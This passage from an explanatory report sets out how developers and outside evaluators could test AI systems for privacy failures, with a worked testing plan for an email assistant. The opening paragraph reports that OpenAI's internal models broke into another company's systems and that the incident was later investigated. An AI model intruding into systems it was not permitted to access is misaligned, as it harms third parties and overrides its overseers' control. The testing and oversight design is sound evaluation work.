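External testers may be unable to examine all the evidence even when they work on site. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating an incident in which its internal models had broken into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

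Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, with the developer allowed to remove only sensitive information. But they mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before publication. The developer could use that right to keep a bad result from being published, so a contract for privacy testing would be more credible without it.

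The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host embedded evaluators. So far the idea has mainly concerned how developers use AI internally. Charnock and colleagues recommend first covering the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. To cover privacy, a developer would have to add memorised personal data and users' logs to that list. The developer would also compete for a small number of qualified evaluators, who may have to give up other testing to take part.

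### A plan for an email assistant

Suppose a developer plans to launch an assistant on 1 September 2027 that reads users' email and can search the web. On 1 March, the developer will begin fine-tuning an existing model on emails from users who have agreed to this. The table assigns each of the five kinds of privacy failure to the testers best placed to find it.

| Failure | Tester | Access | Date in 2027 |
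|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a memorised email | In-house staff, then contracted testers who check a sample | White-box, plus the training emails in a secure room | April and May, with the outside check in June |
| The model reveals that someone's emails were in its training data | Contracted statisticians, with in-house staff planting the canaries | Grey-box, with the probability of each token | Canaries ready by 15 February, results by 15 June |
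| The assistant gives information to the wrong person | Contracted testers, then in-house staff for repeat tests | The full product with invented inboxes, plus records of every tool call | 15 June to 31 July, and after every major change |
| The assistant infers or assembles facts about someone | A university group working with consenting volunteers | Black-box, using early accounts | July |
| The service exposes stored messages | In-house security staff, then independent researchers | Logs and storage systems for staff, ordinary accounts for the researchers | August for staff, from 1 September for the researchers |

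In-house staff lead the memorisation test because they can act on the results during training. Contracted testers then check whether the staff's figures are believable. If staff report that the model reproduces 0.5% of emails, contracted testers who draw 2,000 at random should find about 10 that it reproduces. If they find 30, the difference is too large to be chance, and someone needs to find out why.

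For the second test, the statisticians invent 6,000 emails. They give a randomly chosen half to the developer to plant and keep the other half secret for comparison. Later, they check in the secure room that the planted emails are still in the training data, because a filter that removed them would make the model look safer than it is.

Contracted testers start the search for leaks to the wrong person because they may think of situations that staff would not, such as a user who shares an inbox with her husband. Staff then turn each discovery into hundreds of variations and run them on every new version of the assistant. The Astra results suggest that the contracted testers should also keep a third of their cases secret until the final test. If the assistant does well on the cases staff have seen but badly on the secret ones, the repairs were too narrow.

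The developer should also set its limit on leaks before 15 June. If the limit is one leak in 1,000 ordinary tasks, the developer needs about 3,000 independent ordinary tasks without a leak to conclude with 95% confidence that the model meets it. The contracted testers' hand-made cases can't count towards the 3,000 because they are deliberately harder than ordinary use.

The university group depends on the developer for early accounts, so its agreement should let it publish without the developer's approval. The volunteers can confirm which of the assistant's claims about them are true, and they can withdraw. After launch, independent researchers can plant canaries in ordinary accounts to test the whole service, as Dragos did with AI providers. The developer won't know which accounts belong to the researchers, so it can't treat those accounts differently.

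Someone also has to act on the results. The developer could make one senior employee responsible for answering every finding and send serious disputes to its board, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Kalkar and colleagues would also let testers report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If the developer withheld the training emails, it could not then present the lack of findings as a pass.

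A start-up that builds the same assistant on another company's model could run the last three tests itself or hire people to do so, but it wouldn't have the original training data. It would have to ask the model's developer for the memorisation and membership results, preferably checked by an outsider, and run those two tests itself on any emails it used for fine-tuning.
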